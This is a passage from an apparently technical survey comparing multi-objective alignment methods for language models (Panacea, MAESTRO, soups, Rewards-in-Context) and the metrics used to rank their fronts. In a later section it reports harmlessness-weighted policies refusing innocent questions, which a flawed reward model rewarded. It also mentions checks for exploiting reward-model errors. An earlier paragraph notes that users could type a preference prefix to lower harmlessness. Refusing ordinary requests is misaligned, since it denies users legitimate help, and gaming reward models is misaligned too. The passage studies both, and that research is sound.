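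W₀ + Σ σⱼ uⱼvⱼᵀ + s Σ wᵢ aᵢbᵢᵀ,

where the σⱼ are the shared singular values and each reward i has its own column aᵢ and row bᵢ.

The learned singular values and s start at zero, so the model initially behaves like the original. At each training step, the developer draws preference weights, inserts them into every attention and feed-forward layer, and trains the model on the combined objective. To serve a user, the developer inserts that user's preference weights and runs the model as usual.

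Panacea is closely related to a rewarded soup. Because the preference weights sum to 1, the formula equals

Σ wᵢ (W₀ + Σ σⱼ uⱼvⱼᵀ + s aᵢbᵢᵀ).

This is an average of n experts, with the preference weights as mixing coefficients. The experts share all parameters except one small matrix per layer. Unlike in a rewarded soup, training optimizes the averages themselves, but the parameters still move along a straight line as the preference weights change. Training can choose a good line, as Bone Soups does by hand, but it can't make the parameters follow a curve.

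The main support for Panacea is a theoretical result that maximizing the average recovers the whole front if one model can be best at every w and the attainable set is convex. Lee and colleagues use a weaker form of the first assumption, with the ε described above.

Wang, Kidambi and colleagues published Conditional Language Policy (CLP) in the same year. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a general framework for bringing the preference weights into the attention layers. According to Lee and colleagues, CLP keeps several copies of some of the parameters and combines them in proportions that depend on the preference weights. Training draws these weights evenly from all possible values, and at answering time the developer combines the copies using the user's weights. One main finding was that a baseline that received the weights in its prompt instead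 was particularly sensitive to the distribution they came from. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning* uses similar mechanisms to control how cautious a model is about bad outcomes, so they are not limited to trade-offs between rewards.

Both approaches have practical drawbacks. Parameter conditioning gives each user a different model, which leads to the same batching problem as merging, although Panacea's models differ by only n numbers per layer. A text prefix avoids this problem and needs no new components, but the rest of the prompt can weaken its effect on the answer, and Lee and colleagues think this matters more for long prompts. A plain-language prefix also raises a security question, because anyone who knows the wording can type it. A developer who doesn't want users to turn down harmlessness has to keep their text from being read as a setting.

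### Which preference weights to train on

The developer of a conditioned model has to choose p, and the published methods choose differently.

| Method | Preference weights used in training |
|---|---|
| RiC | None; the prompts contain whatever scores the data have |
| MO-ODPO | Random, from a Dirichlet distribution tuned for each task |
| Multi-objective control | Eleven evenly spaced settings |
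| Panacea | Evenly spread, with extra draws that put all the weight on one reward |
| CLP | Evenly spread |

The *Dirichlet distribution* is the usual way to draw random non-negative numbers that sum to 1. It has one positive parameter αᵢ, called a concentration, for each reward. Reward i's average preference weight is αᵢ divided by the sum of all the concentrations. If every concentration is 1, every combination of preference weights is equally likely. Equal concentrations below 1 favor draws that give one reward nearly all the weight, and equal concentrations above 1 favor draws that weight the rewards about equally. With two rewards, the first preference weight falls between 0.3 and 0.7 in 26 percent of draws at concentrations of (0.5, 0.5), 40 percent at (1, 1), and 80 percent at (5, 5).

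Lee and colleagues trained the same conditioned model with different concentrations and found that the best choice depends on the rewards. For harmlessness and helpfulness, draws concentrated at the center (5, 5) were enough to produce a good front. For humor and helpfulness, the same distribution made the front collapse, and draws from the edges (0.5, 0.5) restored it. Gupta and colleagues had earlier reported that their best concentration was 1.0 on one benchmark and 0.7 on another. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues found that their prompt-conditioned baseline became easier to steer as the distribution narrowed.

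The three-response example suggests an explanation. A model can always ignore the preference weights and give everyone the same response. The table shows how much average reward this loses compared with giving each user their best response. The best single response is C when C is a good compromise, scoring (0.7, 0.7), and either A or B when C scores only (0.4, 0.4).

| Concentrations | Loss when C scores (0.7, 0.7) | Loss when C scores (0.4, 0.4) |
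|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.144 | 0.318 |
| (1, 1) | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| (5, 5) | 0.012 | 0.123 |

If the rewards allow a good compromise and the preference weights drawn in training are mostly near the center, nearly every simulated user wants the compromise. Learning to respond differently to the rest would add only 0.012 to the average reward, which training noise could easily hide. But a user with all the weight on one reward would lose 0.3 by getting the compromise. If the rewards conflict sharply, even central weights are split between users who want A and users who want B, so training gives the model an incentive to use the weights.

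Lee and colleagues' results fit this account. They measured how often two reward models rank a pair of the starting model's responses in the same order, which would happen 50 percent of the time by chance. The harmlessness and helpfulness models agreed on 26 percent of pairs, so they conflict strongly. The humor and helpfulness models agreed on 36 to 38 percent, depending on the dataset. Lee and colleagues do not draw this connection, and elsewhere they call humor and helpfulness the more conflicting pair, which contradicts these figures. The explanation is therefore a conjecture that would need testing on more than two pairs of rewards.

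### MAESTRO's minimax objective

A developer could try several distributions and keep the best, but every attempt is a training run, and the search gets harder with more rewards. Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution during training instead. Its objective is

max over θ, min over α of E[ J_w(θ) ], with w drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with concentrations α.

An *adversary* picks the concentrations that give the current model the lowest average score, and the model trains on preference weights drawn from the distribution they define. As the model improves in one region of the weights, the adversary shifts to another.

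Lee and colleagues have the adversary choose a Dirichlet distribution over the preference weights w instead of the single worst w. They argue that with a single w, training would improve the model only at that point, and the point would jump around as the model changed. They keep every concentration parameter between 0.001 and 100, so the distribution always covers a neighborhood of weights. With two rewards, the lowest average the adversary can reach is then at most about 0.14·L above the true worst case, where L measures how fast the weighted sum of rewards can change as w changes.

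The minimax objective can rate a perfect model and a worse one equally, as the three-response example shows. With C at (0.7, 0.7), a perfect model gives each user their best response, and its lowest score is 0.7, for users with w between 0.3 and 0.7. A model that always answers C also has a lowest score of 0.7, although it is worse for everyone outside that range. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a model that is best at every w satisfies the minimax objective, but that a model can satisfy the objective without being best at every w. The adversary looks for preference weights where the score is low, even when that score is the best attainable. Comparing each score with the best attainable one would fix this, but the developer would need a separate training run at each w to find that best score.

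### How MAESTRO trains

Training starts with every concentration at 1, so that all preference weights are equally likely. Each iteration has four steps.

1. Draw preference weights for 8 prompts, generate the responses and score them with every reward model.
2. Use these scores to update the concentrations.
3. Draw preference weights for 64 more prompts from the new distribution, and generate and score responses.
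4. Update the language model with PPO, using the weighted sum of rewards.

The prompt starts with a sentence stating the preference weights, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." A longer passage then describes each objective, with an instruction to prioritize those with higher percentages. The description of humor, for instance, specifies short, casual replies with light asides. Lee and colleagues show one trained model's answers to a question about which animals a person can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists animals. With equal weights, it also adds a reminder about licenses and local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer.

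In step 2, the adversary doesn't use the raw rewards, since a reward with larger numbers would dominate. It compares each response with the other seven in the batch, on each reward separately. If a response's reward is d higher than another's, it earns σ(d) from that comparison, which is 0.5 for a tie. The average over the seven comparisons is the response's score on that reward, and the weighted sum of these scores is its payoff R. The update is

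αᵢ ← αᵢ · exp(−η gᵢ),

where gᵢ is the average over the batch of (R − b) · (log wᵢ − ψ(αᵢ) + ψ(α₁ + … + αₙ)).

Here b is the batch's average payoff, η is a step size of 0.1 (0.3 with three rewards), and ψ is the digamma function, which is related to factorials. The second factor measures how much more likely the draw w becomes as αᵢ rises. So gᵢ estimates how the model's average payoff changes with αᵢ, and the adversary moves αᵢ in the direction that should lower it.

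For example, suppose both concentrations are 1, and for simplicity the batch has only four draws. Two are balanced, at (0.5, 0.5), with payoffs of 0.4. The others are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), with payoffs of 0.6. The average payoff is 0.5. With both concentrations at 1, the second factor is just log wᵢ + 1, which is 0.307 for a preference weight of 0.5, 0.895 for 0.9 and −1.303 for 0.1. This gives

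gᵢ = (2 · (−0.1) · 0.307 + 0.1 · 0.895 + 0.1 · (−1.303)) / 4 = −0.026

for both rewards. Both concentrations rise from 1 to about 1.003, which makes balanced draws slightly more likely. A single update changes little. But one pass over the 30,000 training prompts of BeaverTails, in batches of 64, allows about 470 updates, and that many steps of this size would multiply both concentrations by about 3.3.

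Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the update is a heuristic. Each payoff depends on the other responses in the batch, but the calculation ignores this, so the adversary does not follow the exact gradient of the minimax objective. The theory motivates the method, and the evidence for it is experimental.

### The ablation

To isolate the adversary's contribution, Lee and colleagues trained the same model on HH-RLHF with the concentrations fixed at (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) or (5, 5). For harmlessness and helpfulness, (5, 5) was the best of the three, and MAESTRO's front covered the same range with a modestly better trade-off at every point. For humor and helpfulness, (5, 5) was the worst and none of the three covered the whole front, so no fixed choice worked for both pairs. MAESTRO's lead was much larger on this second pair.

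The ablation supports the method, but Lee and colleagues tried only three fixed distributions, all symmetric, so a tuned one might come closer to the method's results. Their explanation is also uncertain. They observe that the weighted sum is much lower near the center than at the ends, and conclude that the adversary concentrates on balanced preference weights. But fixing the distribution near the center made the front for humor and helpfulness collapse. Perhaps the adversary moves to the center only after the model has learned the extremes, or never moves as far as (5, 5). A plot of the concentrations over training would help settle this, since the finished fronts don't show how the adversary moved.

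They varied other parts of the method. Rescaling each reward by its known range worked about as well as comparing responses within the batch, so the main advantage of the comparison is that the developer does not need to know the ranges. Making the comparison sharper or softer changed little. Removing the description of the objectives and leaving only the percentages reduced coverage at the extremes, especially for humor and helpfulness.

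The adversary cannot create a trade-off when the rewards barely conflict. In one summarization test, the two reward models agreed on 44 percent of pairs, close to chance. MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries at every setting, so its front shrank to a single point. Even MORLHF's front spread out only slightly.

### The KL penalty on a shared model

A conditioned model can need a weaker KL penalty than an expert. Lee and colleagues explain this by considering a model that ignores the preference weights completely. Averaged over symmetric draws, each of n rewards counts only 1/n, so the model's best policy is

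π₀(y|x) · exp((r₁ + … + rₙ) / (nβ)) / Z(x).

An expert trained only on the first reward has r₁/β in the exponent. The shared model would need a penalty strength of β/n to give r₁ the same influence.

A model that follows the preference weights perfectly would need no such correction, since it would already match MORLHF at the same β. Real models follow the weights only partly. When Lee and colleagues divided β by the number of rewards, from 0.2 to 0.1 for two rewards and to 0.067 for three, the fronts improved. They take this as a sign that their model had only partly learned to use the preference weights in the training time available. The runs with the weaker penalty also had a higher limit on KL divergence, so some of the gain may come from moving further from the reference model.

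## How are fronts compared, and which methods do best?

If one method's front lies entirely outside another's, a plot is enough to show which is better. More often, the two fronts cross, or one extends further while the other comes closer to the ideal. Researchers therefore summarize each front with a few metrics, and the ranking can depend on which metric they use.

### Four measures

Lee and colleagues use four measures, computed on a grid of preference weights (eleven settings for two rewards).

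- *Hypervolume* is the size of the region between a front and a chosen reference point. A combination of scores belongs to the region if it is at least as good as the reference point and some policy on the front matches or beats it on every reward.
- *Inner product* is the weighted sum of rewards that a user gets at their own preference weights, averaged over the grid.
- *Minimum scalarized return* is the lowest of those weighted sums, which belongs to the worst-served user.
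- *Preference gap* is the highest weighted sum minus the lowest.

Higher is better for the first three, and lower is better for the gap.

Suppose three policies score (0.2, 0.9), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.2), and the reference point is (0, 0). The hypervolume is the area of the region these policies dominate. Where the first reward is between 0 and 0.2, the region reaches 0.9 on the second, for an area of 0.18. From 0.2 to 0.6 it reaches 0.6 and adds 0.24, and from 0.6 to 0.9 it reaches 0.2 and adds 0.06, for a total of 0.48.

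The next table applies all four measures to three invented models at preference weights (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0). One gives each user the best of the three policies for their weights. Another uses the same policies but swaps the two extremes, so a user who cares only about the second reward gets (0.9, 0.2). The third gives every user (0.6, 0.6).

| Model | Hypervolume | Inner product | Minimum scalarized return | Preference gap |
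|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the preference weights | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Swaps the extremes | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Ignores the preference weights | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0 |

Hypervolume does not depend on whether users get the policies they asked for. The preference gap is smallest for the model that does not adjust to user preferences, so Lee and colleagues warn against using the gap as the only metric.

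The last two measures also depend on each reward's zero point, which is arbitrary for a reward model trained on comparisons. Adding 2 to every score on the first reward leaves the policies unchanged, but the minimum scalarized return of the model that follows the weights becomes 0.9, compared with 0.6 for the model that ignores them, and both preference gaps become 2.0.

He and colleagues also measure how well the preference weights control a model's outputs. They rank the outputs by how far they lean toward one reward and compare that order with the order of the weights, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when the two orders agree completely. They conclude that their method beats all the baselines on this measure, but by their own figures MORLHF also scores 1.00 on both pairs of rewards.

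### Moving the reference point

The choice of reference point can reverse a hypervolume ranking. Suppose one front has two specialist policies, at (0.2, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.2), and another has a single policy at (0.6, 0.6). Measured from (0, 0), the specialists' hypervolume is 0.32 and the single policy's is 0.36. Measured from (−1, −1), the specialists' is 3.12 and the single policy's is 2.56. A distant reference point favors extreme policies because a small gain on one reward then adds a long strip of area.

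A smaller move is enough to reverse the ranking. The two fronts tie when the reference point is at about −0.07 on each reward. *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) uses a reference point of −0.1 on each reward, where the specialists would win 0.51 to 0.49.

Lee and colleagues instead derive the reference point from the results. They take the lowest score that any method got on each reward and subtract a tenth of the range. With only the two fronts above, the reference point is 0.13 on each reward, and the single policy has the larger hypervolume, 0.22 to 0.10. If a third method is added whose one policy scores (−1, −1), the reference point falls to −1.19 and the specialists have the larger hypervolume, 3.88 to 3.20, although neither front has changed. A paper can guard against this by reporting hypervolumes from several reference points, or by giving every policy's scores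 so that readers can calculate their own.

Hypervolumes from different papers are not comparable. Gu and colleagues report 0.753 for ParetoHqD and Lee and colleagues report 10.59 for MAESTRO, both for helpfulness and harmlessness, but the units and reference points differ.

### What a plot leaves out

A plot of reward scores does not show KL divergence, so a method can appear better only because its KL penalty was looser. Zhou and colleagues plotted the divergence next to the rewards, but none of the four measures above includes it.

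The scale of the rewards can also affect how methods rank. Multiplying one reward by 10 multiplies every hypervolume by 10 if the reference point is rescaled too, so the ranking by hypervolume stays the same. But the ranking by inner product can change, because the enlarged reward dominates the weighted sum at most weight settings, which can favor a method that does well on that reward alone.

Fronts also improve when researchers evaluate more policies and keep the best, as Zhou and colleagues did with their checkpoints. Even without such selection, running a method at more settings of the preference weights can raise its hypervolume. For example, He and colleagues ran their own method at eleven settings and MORLHF at five (0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1). If the true front were a quarter circle of radius 1 and both methods landed exactly on it, eleven evenly spaced settings would give a hypervolume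 of 0.74 from (0, 0), and those five would give 0.67.

Finally, two rewards may conflict so little that one policy can be nearly best on both. The front is then small, and a difference in hypervolume mostly reflects how well each method trained that policy. The summarization rewards in Lee and colleagues' main comparison are an example. The two reward models agree on 43.6 percent of response pairs, close to chance, and many settings of the preference weights produce policies that are dominated by policies from other settings.

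### Estimating the best attainable front

Researchers usually treat MORLHF as the standard to match, but its policies may fall well short of the best attainable. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) estimate the true limit for a single reward without training anything.

Their method uses the exponential formula for the KL-penalized optimum, which reweights the reference model's responses. Draw n responses y₁, …, yₙ to a prompt from the reference model, score them, and give each one the share

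pᵢ = exp(r(yᵢ)/β) / Σ exp(r(yⱼ)/β).

The average reward under these shares, r̄ = Σ pᵢ r(yᵢ), estimates the expected reward of the best policy at that β. The same samples give its KL divergence from the reference model:

KL ≈ r̄/β − log( (1/n) Σ exp(r(yⱼ)/β) ).

Repeating the calculation for many values of β traces the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence.

In the earlier example with three equally likely responses, the weighted sums at equal preference weights were 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. At β = 0.1 the shares are 0.422, 0.422 and 0.155, so the average reward is 0.484 and the KL divergence is 4.845 − 4.763, or about 0.08. Both match the values found directly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that the gain in average reward over the reference model equals β times the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. Here the gain is 0.1 × (0.081 + 0.097), or 0.018. This equals the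 difference, before rounding, between 0.484 and the reference model's 0.467.

They applied the method to summarization with a 1-billion-parameter model and to safety with a 7-billion-parameter model. The estimates usually settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt but needed more at small β. The final curves used 10,000. PPO and GRPO both fell far below the limit at every KL divergence tested, even though the comparison used the best runs from an extensive search over training settings. *Best-of-N sampling*, which draws N responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the limit throughout.

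The same idea could give a true front for several rewards, although the experiments cover only one at a time. The second theorem covers training on one reward and measuring another, so the weighted sum of rewards can set each sample's share, and each reward can be averaged separately using those shares. Choosing β at each setting of the preference weights to keep the KL divergence fixed would give the whole front at that divergence, because the policies within a fixed KL divergence form a convex set. One batch of scored samples would serve every setting and every method under comparison.

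Such a front would still have limits as a standard:

- With n samples, the estimated KL divergence can never exceed log n, which is 6.9 for 1,000 samples and 9.2 for 10,000. Policies that have drifted further are out of range.
- The limit applies to all possible policies, and a given network may be unable to represent the best ones.
- It is a limit on reward model scores, including their errors. If a reward model overrates a response by 0.5, the optimum at β = 1 favors that response 1.6 times too strongly, and at β = 0.1 about 148 times. A policy that reaches the limit at a small β may therefore be worse by human judgment than one that falls short.

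Best-of-N could also serve as a baseline for several rewards, by selecting the response with the highest weighted sum of rewards. It needs no training and works for any preference weights, but it takes N times the computation for each answer and needs the reward models at inference time.

### The October 2026 comparison

The broadest recent comparison comes from Lee and colleagues, who tested their own method, MAESTRO, against five others. They started every method from LLaMA-2-7B with LoRA adapters and used BeaverTails, HH-RLHF and a summarization dataset of Reddit posts. The table gives average hypervolumes over five random seeds for BeaverTails and summarization, and the GPU hours for the harmlessness and helpfulness pair on BeaverTails. MORLHF's results appear only as plotted fronts.

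| Method | GPU hours | Harmless, helpful | Humorous, helpful | Good summary, faithful summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 101.94 | plotted only | plotted only | plotted only |
| Rewarded soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |

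MAESTRO beats Bone Soups by 12 percent on harmlessness and helpfulness and by 27 percent on humor and helpfulness. The two are practically tied on summarization, since MAESTRO's hypervolume varied by 0.11 between seeds. Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO's fronts match or exceed MORLHF's on the assistant tasks.

On both BeaverTails pairs, MAESTRO also came first on the other three measures. On summarization, the ranking depends on the measure. Panacea had the highest inner product (0.670, against 0.604 for MAESTRO) but ranked last on hypervolume, minimum scalarized return and preference gap. Its weighted sums ranged from −0.6 for the worst-served user, the lowest of any method, to about 2.5 for the best-served user, the highest of any method. MAESTRO ranked only fourth of the five methods on minimum scalarized return.

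The comparison is fairer than most because MAESTRO and both kinds of soup use the same PPO settings. MAESTRO had a better front than Bone Soups at each of three learning rates. Panacea had no code that would run in this setup, so Lee and colleagues reimplemented it and tried three learning rates.

Lee and colleagues ran Bone Soups without its final step, which moves the parameters further from the starting model, because the published code tunes that step on data that overlap with the training set. This was a reasonable precaution, but the step had improved the method's fronts in 2025. They also found that Bone Soups' front collapsed at a skew of 0.6, the value that Xie and colleagues recommend, so they used 0.7 instead. In Xie and colleagues' own question-answering tests, skews of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 had given similar results.

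MODPO and output mixing are missing from the comparison, as is He and colleagues' multi-objective control.

### Scores from unseen reward models

To check whether any method had exploited errors in the training reward models, Lee and colleagues scored each method's existing responses for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models that no method had trained on.

MAESTRO's front was still the outermost on BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. On both datasets, the Rewards-in-Context front fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its training, which teaches the model to reproduce particular reward models' scores instead of the qualities those scores are meant to measure. The result is still surprising, because reinforcement learning is usually the method that exploits a reward model's errors.

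The test also exposed a fault in the HH-RLHF harmlessness model. Policies with most of their preference weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model gave these refusals high scores, so over-refusal looked like harmlessness on the original HH-RLHF fronts. The unseen reward model gave them low scores, so the harmless half of every method's front got worse on both rewards. The problem did not arise on BeaverTails, where the prompts really are harmful and a refusal is often the right answer.

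Reward models not used in training are a better check than those that were, but they learn from similar human judgments and may share some errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging several reward models brings the trained policy's true reward closer to the ideal, provided the models' errors cancel out on average. The same condition applies to a panel of judges, and averaging would not remove a bias toward long answers that all the judges share.

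In another test, Lee and colleagues trained a policy on harmlessness and helpfulness, then prompted it, without further training, to trade humor against helpfulness. They also ran the test with the two pairs swapped. The policies covered most of a front, with a range four to five times as wide as the starting model's with the same prompts. Both pairs include helpfulness, so only one objective was new in each test.

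### Training and serving costs

The GPU hours in the table depend almost entirely on the number of training runs. MORLHF's eleven runs and the soups' two averaged 9.27 hours each, and MAESTRO's single run took 8.95. Rewards-in-Context and Panacea train one model each but need extra stages or passes over the data. If MORLHF still took about 3.5 times as many GPU hours as MODPO, as it did in 2023, training eleven MODPO policies would take roughly 29 hours.

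These totals don't include the search for good settings, so a method that takes 9 GPU hours once its settings are known can need far more to set up. Lee and colleagues' unsuccessful attempt to reproduce MO-ODPO covered three learning rates, three concentrations and two penalty strengths, and a full grid of those would be 18 runs.

Published comparisons also differ in which training they count. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes HoE, which extracts adapters from existing single-reward models and trains small routing networks to combine them. The paper's comparison table lists zero trained models for HoE, rewarded soups and output mixing, because it takes the single-reward experts as given. That is fair for a developer who can download suitable experts. Lee and colleagues point out that for anyone else using HoE,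 training those experts takes the most resources.

The computation needed to answer prompts can matter more than the computation needed for training. Output mixing could use the same two experts that a soup uses, with the same 18.53 GPU hours of training, but its second pass per token doubles the computation for every answer. For a company that answers millions of prompts, this extra computation would soon outweigh a difference of ten GPU hours in training.

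### Comparisons that rank the methods differently

In April 2026, He and colleagues compared their method with three others on assistant prompts. Average hypervolumes over two pairs of rewards were 12.2 for multi-objective control, 8.0 for Rewards-in-Context, 7.9 for MORLHF and 7.5 for rewarded soups. Rewards-in-Context beat rewarded soups by 4 percent for harmlessness and helpfulness and by 10 percent for humor and helpfulness. But in Lee and colleagues' BeaverTails tests, rewarded soups beat Rewards-in-Context on the same pairs, by 33 and 22 percent respectively.

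The datasets may explain part of this. BeaverTails prompts are longer than HH-RLHF prompts, which could weaken the effect of the target scores that Rewards-in-Context puts in the prompt but would not hurt a soup in the same way. Neither group tested this explanation. In He and colleagues' results, MORLHF and Rewards-in-Context are less than 1 percent apart and MORLHF had only five settings, so their order means little.

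MORLHF's ranking varies even more between papers. Li, Du and colleagues call it the theoretical upper bound, and report that HoE approaches it and dominates rewarded soups and output mixing in seven two-reward tests. In He and colleagues' comparison, a single conditioned model beats MORLHF by 54 percent. A single model that serves every user should not beat policies trained for one user each, unless those policies are far from their optimum or the single model has moved further from the reference model. The PPO results in *Theoretical Limits* make the first explanation plausible, but nobody can rule out the second without KL divergences for both methods.

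In Kong and colleagues' comparison, another method, Evolutionary Soups, had the best hypervolume on three tasks among the methods that can adjust to new preference weights without retraining. It uses a small network to choose the mixing coefficients for each layer of the model, depending on the text so far, and trains a population of such networks by evolutionary search. The search keeps the networks that add the most hypervolume, which could give the method an advantage when hypervolume is also used for evaluation. Two results partly address this concern: the tests used unseen prompts, and the method also led on the weighted sum and the Chebyshev score.

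In all four of these papers, the new method performs best. The ranking of the older methods is probably more reliable than that result, since the researchers have less reason to tune one baseline harder than another. Among these, Bone Soups beat rewarded soups on all three of Lee and colleagues' reward pairs, as it had in Xie and colleagues' original experiments. A possible reason, given in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, is that experts that differ too much can merge into a model that does poorly on every reward. Bone Soups keeps its experts closer together by training each one on a mixture of rewards.

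### The largest tests so far

Most of the evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, most often LLaMA-2-7B, which dates from 2023. Shi and colleagues mixed the outputs of two 13-billion-parameter models with those of a smaller one. Gupta and colleagues trained MO-ODPO on PaLM 2, a Google model that Lee and colleagues describe as larger than their own. Model size may affect how the methods rank as well as their scores. Lee and colleagues suspect that the spread of MO-ODPO's front depends on how readily the starting model responds to instructions. If so, conditioned policies would have an advantage on stronger models.

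Experiments with many rewards at once are rare too. Li, Du and colleagues tested 14 objectives and 200 preference-weight settings, but spread the objectives over six benchmarks. Rame and colleagues averaged four language experts, and Ren and colleagues used five objectives on small ranking networks. Hamidieh and colleagues used a pool of 49 experts, but only to match a single policy at a time.

Lee and colleagues tested at most three rewards and evaluated the three-reward fronts at 13 settings of the preference weights. A grid in steps of 0.1 has 66 settings, so they did not measure most of the trade-offs between three rewards.

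## How is one policy chosen from the front?

Hypervolume ranks whole fronts, but each user talks to one policy at a time, so someone has to choose a policy from the front. This is easier when a person chooses only for themselves than when one policy has to serve many people.

Consider four invented policies. The last column shows which preference weights on helpfulness make each policy the best choice by weighted sum.

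| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Best when helpfulness has a preference weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | above 0.66 |
| P2 | 0.77 | 0.45 | from 0.48 to 0.66 |
| P3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | from 0.40 to 0.48 |
| P4 | 0.20 | 0.90 | below 0.40 |

### Stated preference weights

The most direct method is to ask the user for preference weights and serve the policy trained for them. With a rewarded soup, these preference weights may be the wrong coefficients for mixing the models, so Rame and colleagues also try searching for coefficients on validation prompts.

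The search needs few prompts to avoid choosing a much worse policy. At a preference weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, P1 scores 0.690, P2 scores 0.674 and P3 scores 0.560. If the gap between two policies on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 0.3, about 20 prompts make the average gap between P1 and P3 twice its standard error. Separating P1 from P2 by the same margin takes about 1,400 prompts, but choosing P2 over P1 lowers the score by only 0.016.

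The search also needs a formula for what the user wants so that a program can score each candidate, and most users don't have such a formula.

### Why 70/30 does not give a 70/30 result

The weights in a weighted sum set how much of one reward makes up for a loss in another. They don't set the proportions of the qualities in the chosen policy, as a user who asks for 70 percent helpfulness and 30 percent harmlessness may expect. At (0.7, 0.3), one point of helpfulness is worth 2.33 points of harmlessness. Moving from P2 to P1 loses only 1.92 points of harmlessness for each point of helpfulness gained, so the user gets P1, which scores 0.90 on helpfulness and 0.20 on harmlessness. The user would also get P1 at 90/10, but P2 at 60/40.

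The result also depends on the units of the rewards. If the harmlessness model's scores were all doubled, the policy chosen at 70/30 would be P2. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) notes more generally that the relation between preferences and outcomes is complex because both rewards and policies are non-linear.

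Models that read the weights in the prompt add another source of mismatch between the requested trade-off and the model's behavior. In MAESTRO, Lee and colleagues include an instruction in every prompt to prioritize objectives with higher percentages. Read literally, that instruction is the same at 55/45 and at 95/5, so any difference in the model's behavior has to come from training. *MATO* (2026) puts the stated weights in a fixed prompt and treats them as a starting point. As the model writes its answer, the method optimizes a second set of weights for combining next-token distributions.

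Changing the preference weights usually shifts a policy's behavior in the expected direction. In *Beyond Compromise* (2026), moving the weights from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1) changed the reward scores as expected, and answers became more detailed as the weight on helpfulness rose. Users need to try a set of weights to see how much the behavior changes.

### Inferring preference weights from comparisons

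People find it easier to say that they prefer one film to another than to say that they like a film "0.4 much". *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) gives this example and adds that comparisons tend to be more consistent over time, whereas numerical ratings can change with a person's mood. Several methods therefore infer the weights from choices between two items.

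*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) estimates a user's preference weights by asking the user to choose between pairs of responses that reward models have already scored. If one response is more helpful and the other more harmless, the pair has a break-even weight on helpfulness. Users whose weight is above it should pick the helpful response, and users below it should pick the harmless one. The method first treats all weights as equally likely, then asks about the pair whose break-even weight splits the probability in half. After the user answers, it multiplies the probability on the side that fits the answer by 1 − γ and the probability on the other side by γ, then rescales. The constant γ allows for mistaken answers.

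Suppose γ = 0.1 and a user's true weight is 0.7. The first pair has a break-even weight of 0.5, and the user picks the helpful response. The second pair has a break-even weight of 0.72, and the user picks the harmless response. The third has a break-even weight of 0.60, and the user picks the helpful response. After these three answers, 72 percent of the belief lies between 0.60 and 0.72.

With γ = 0, a single careless answer would permanently rule out the true weight. Earlier methods allowed for careless answers by assuming that people follow the Bradley-Terry model with a guessed level of reliability. Oh and colleagues prove that, when questions are chosen at random, this estimate can fail to converge to the true weight. If the guess is too low, answers that are more consistent than the model predicts are mistaken for evidence of an extreme preference.

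The method's most informative questions are the ones on which the user is nearly indifferent, but people answer those least reliably. The experiments also generate the users' answers from the same reward functions the method uses for its estimates. A real person may disagree with the reward model about which response is more helpful, and the method would wrongly count that disagreement as a preference for harmlessness.

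In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) learn a set of base reward functions from comparisons labeled by who made each one, instead of using predefined rewards. A weighted sum of these functions approximates each person's reward. A new user answers 10 to 20 questions, each targeting the combination of base functions for which the current estimate of the user's weights is least certain. The developer then steers the language model toward the estimated reward as it generates text.

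With simulated users, five answers were enough to predict preferences better than a standard reward model. With real users, the personalized answers beat GPT-4o's default answers 67 percent of the time. That comparison does not show how much of the gain came from fitting the individual, since some changes would please nearly everyone. Users also cannot inspect the coefficients and correct them, because many different sets of base functions can produce the same predictions, so no single function has a fixed meaning.

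Answers from earlier users can reduce the number of questions needed to choose a policy for a new user. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) models users who arrive one after another, answer a fixed number of questions and leave. Their hidden preferences come from one unknown distribution, and the system keeps the data from every finished session. With a good estimate of that distribution, the system needs fewer questions for typical users, but someone with unusual preferences has to give more evidence to overcome it.

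A developer can also ask people to compare whole policies. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that finds a near-optimal policy with a number of comparisons that grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives. The user compares either two policies or two small weighted sets of example runs. The theory assumes a fully known decision problem, which a conversation is not. But comparing sets of examples still suits language models, because people can judge a model's policy only by reading samples of its answers.

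### A floor on one reward

Many people could say how harmless a model has to be but not what weight harmlessness deserves. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* similarly argues that it is unclear what weights like "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" imply. Its method, MOPO, maximizes one primary objective minus a KL penalty, while keeping every other objective above a set minimum.

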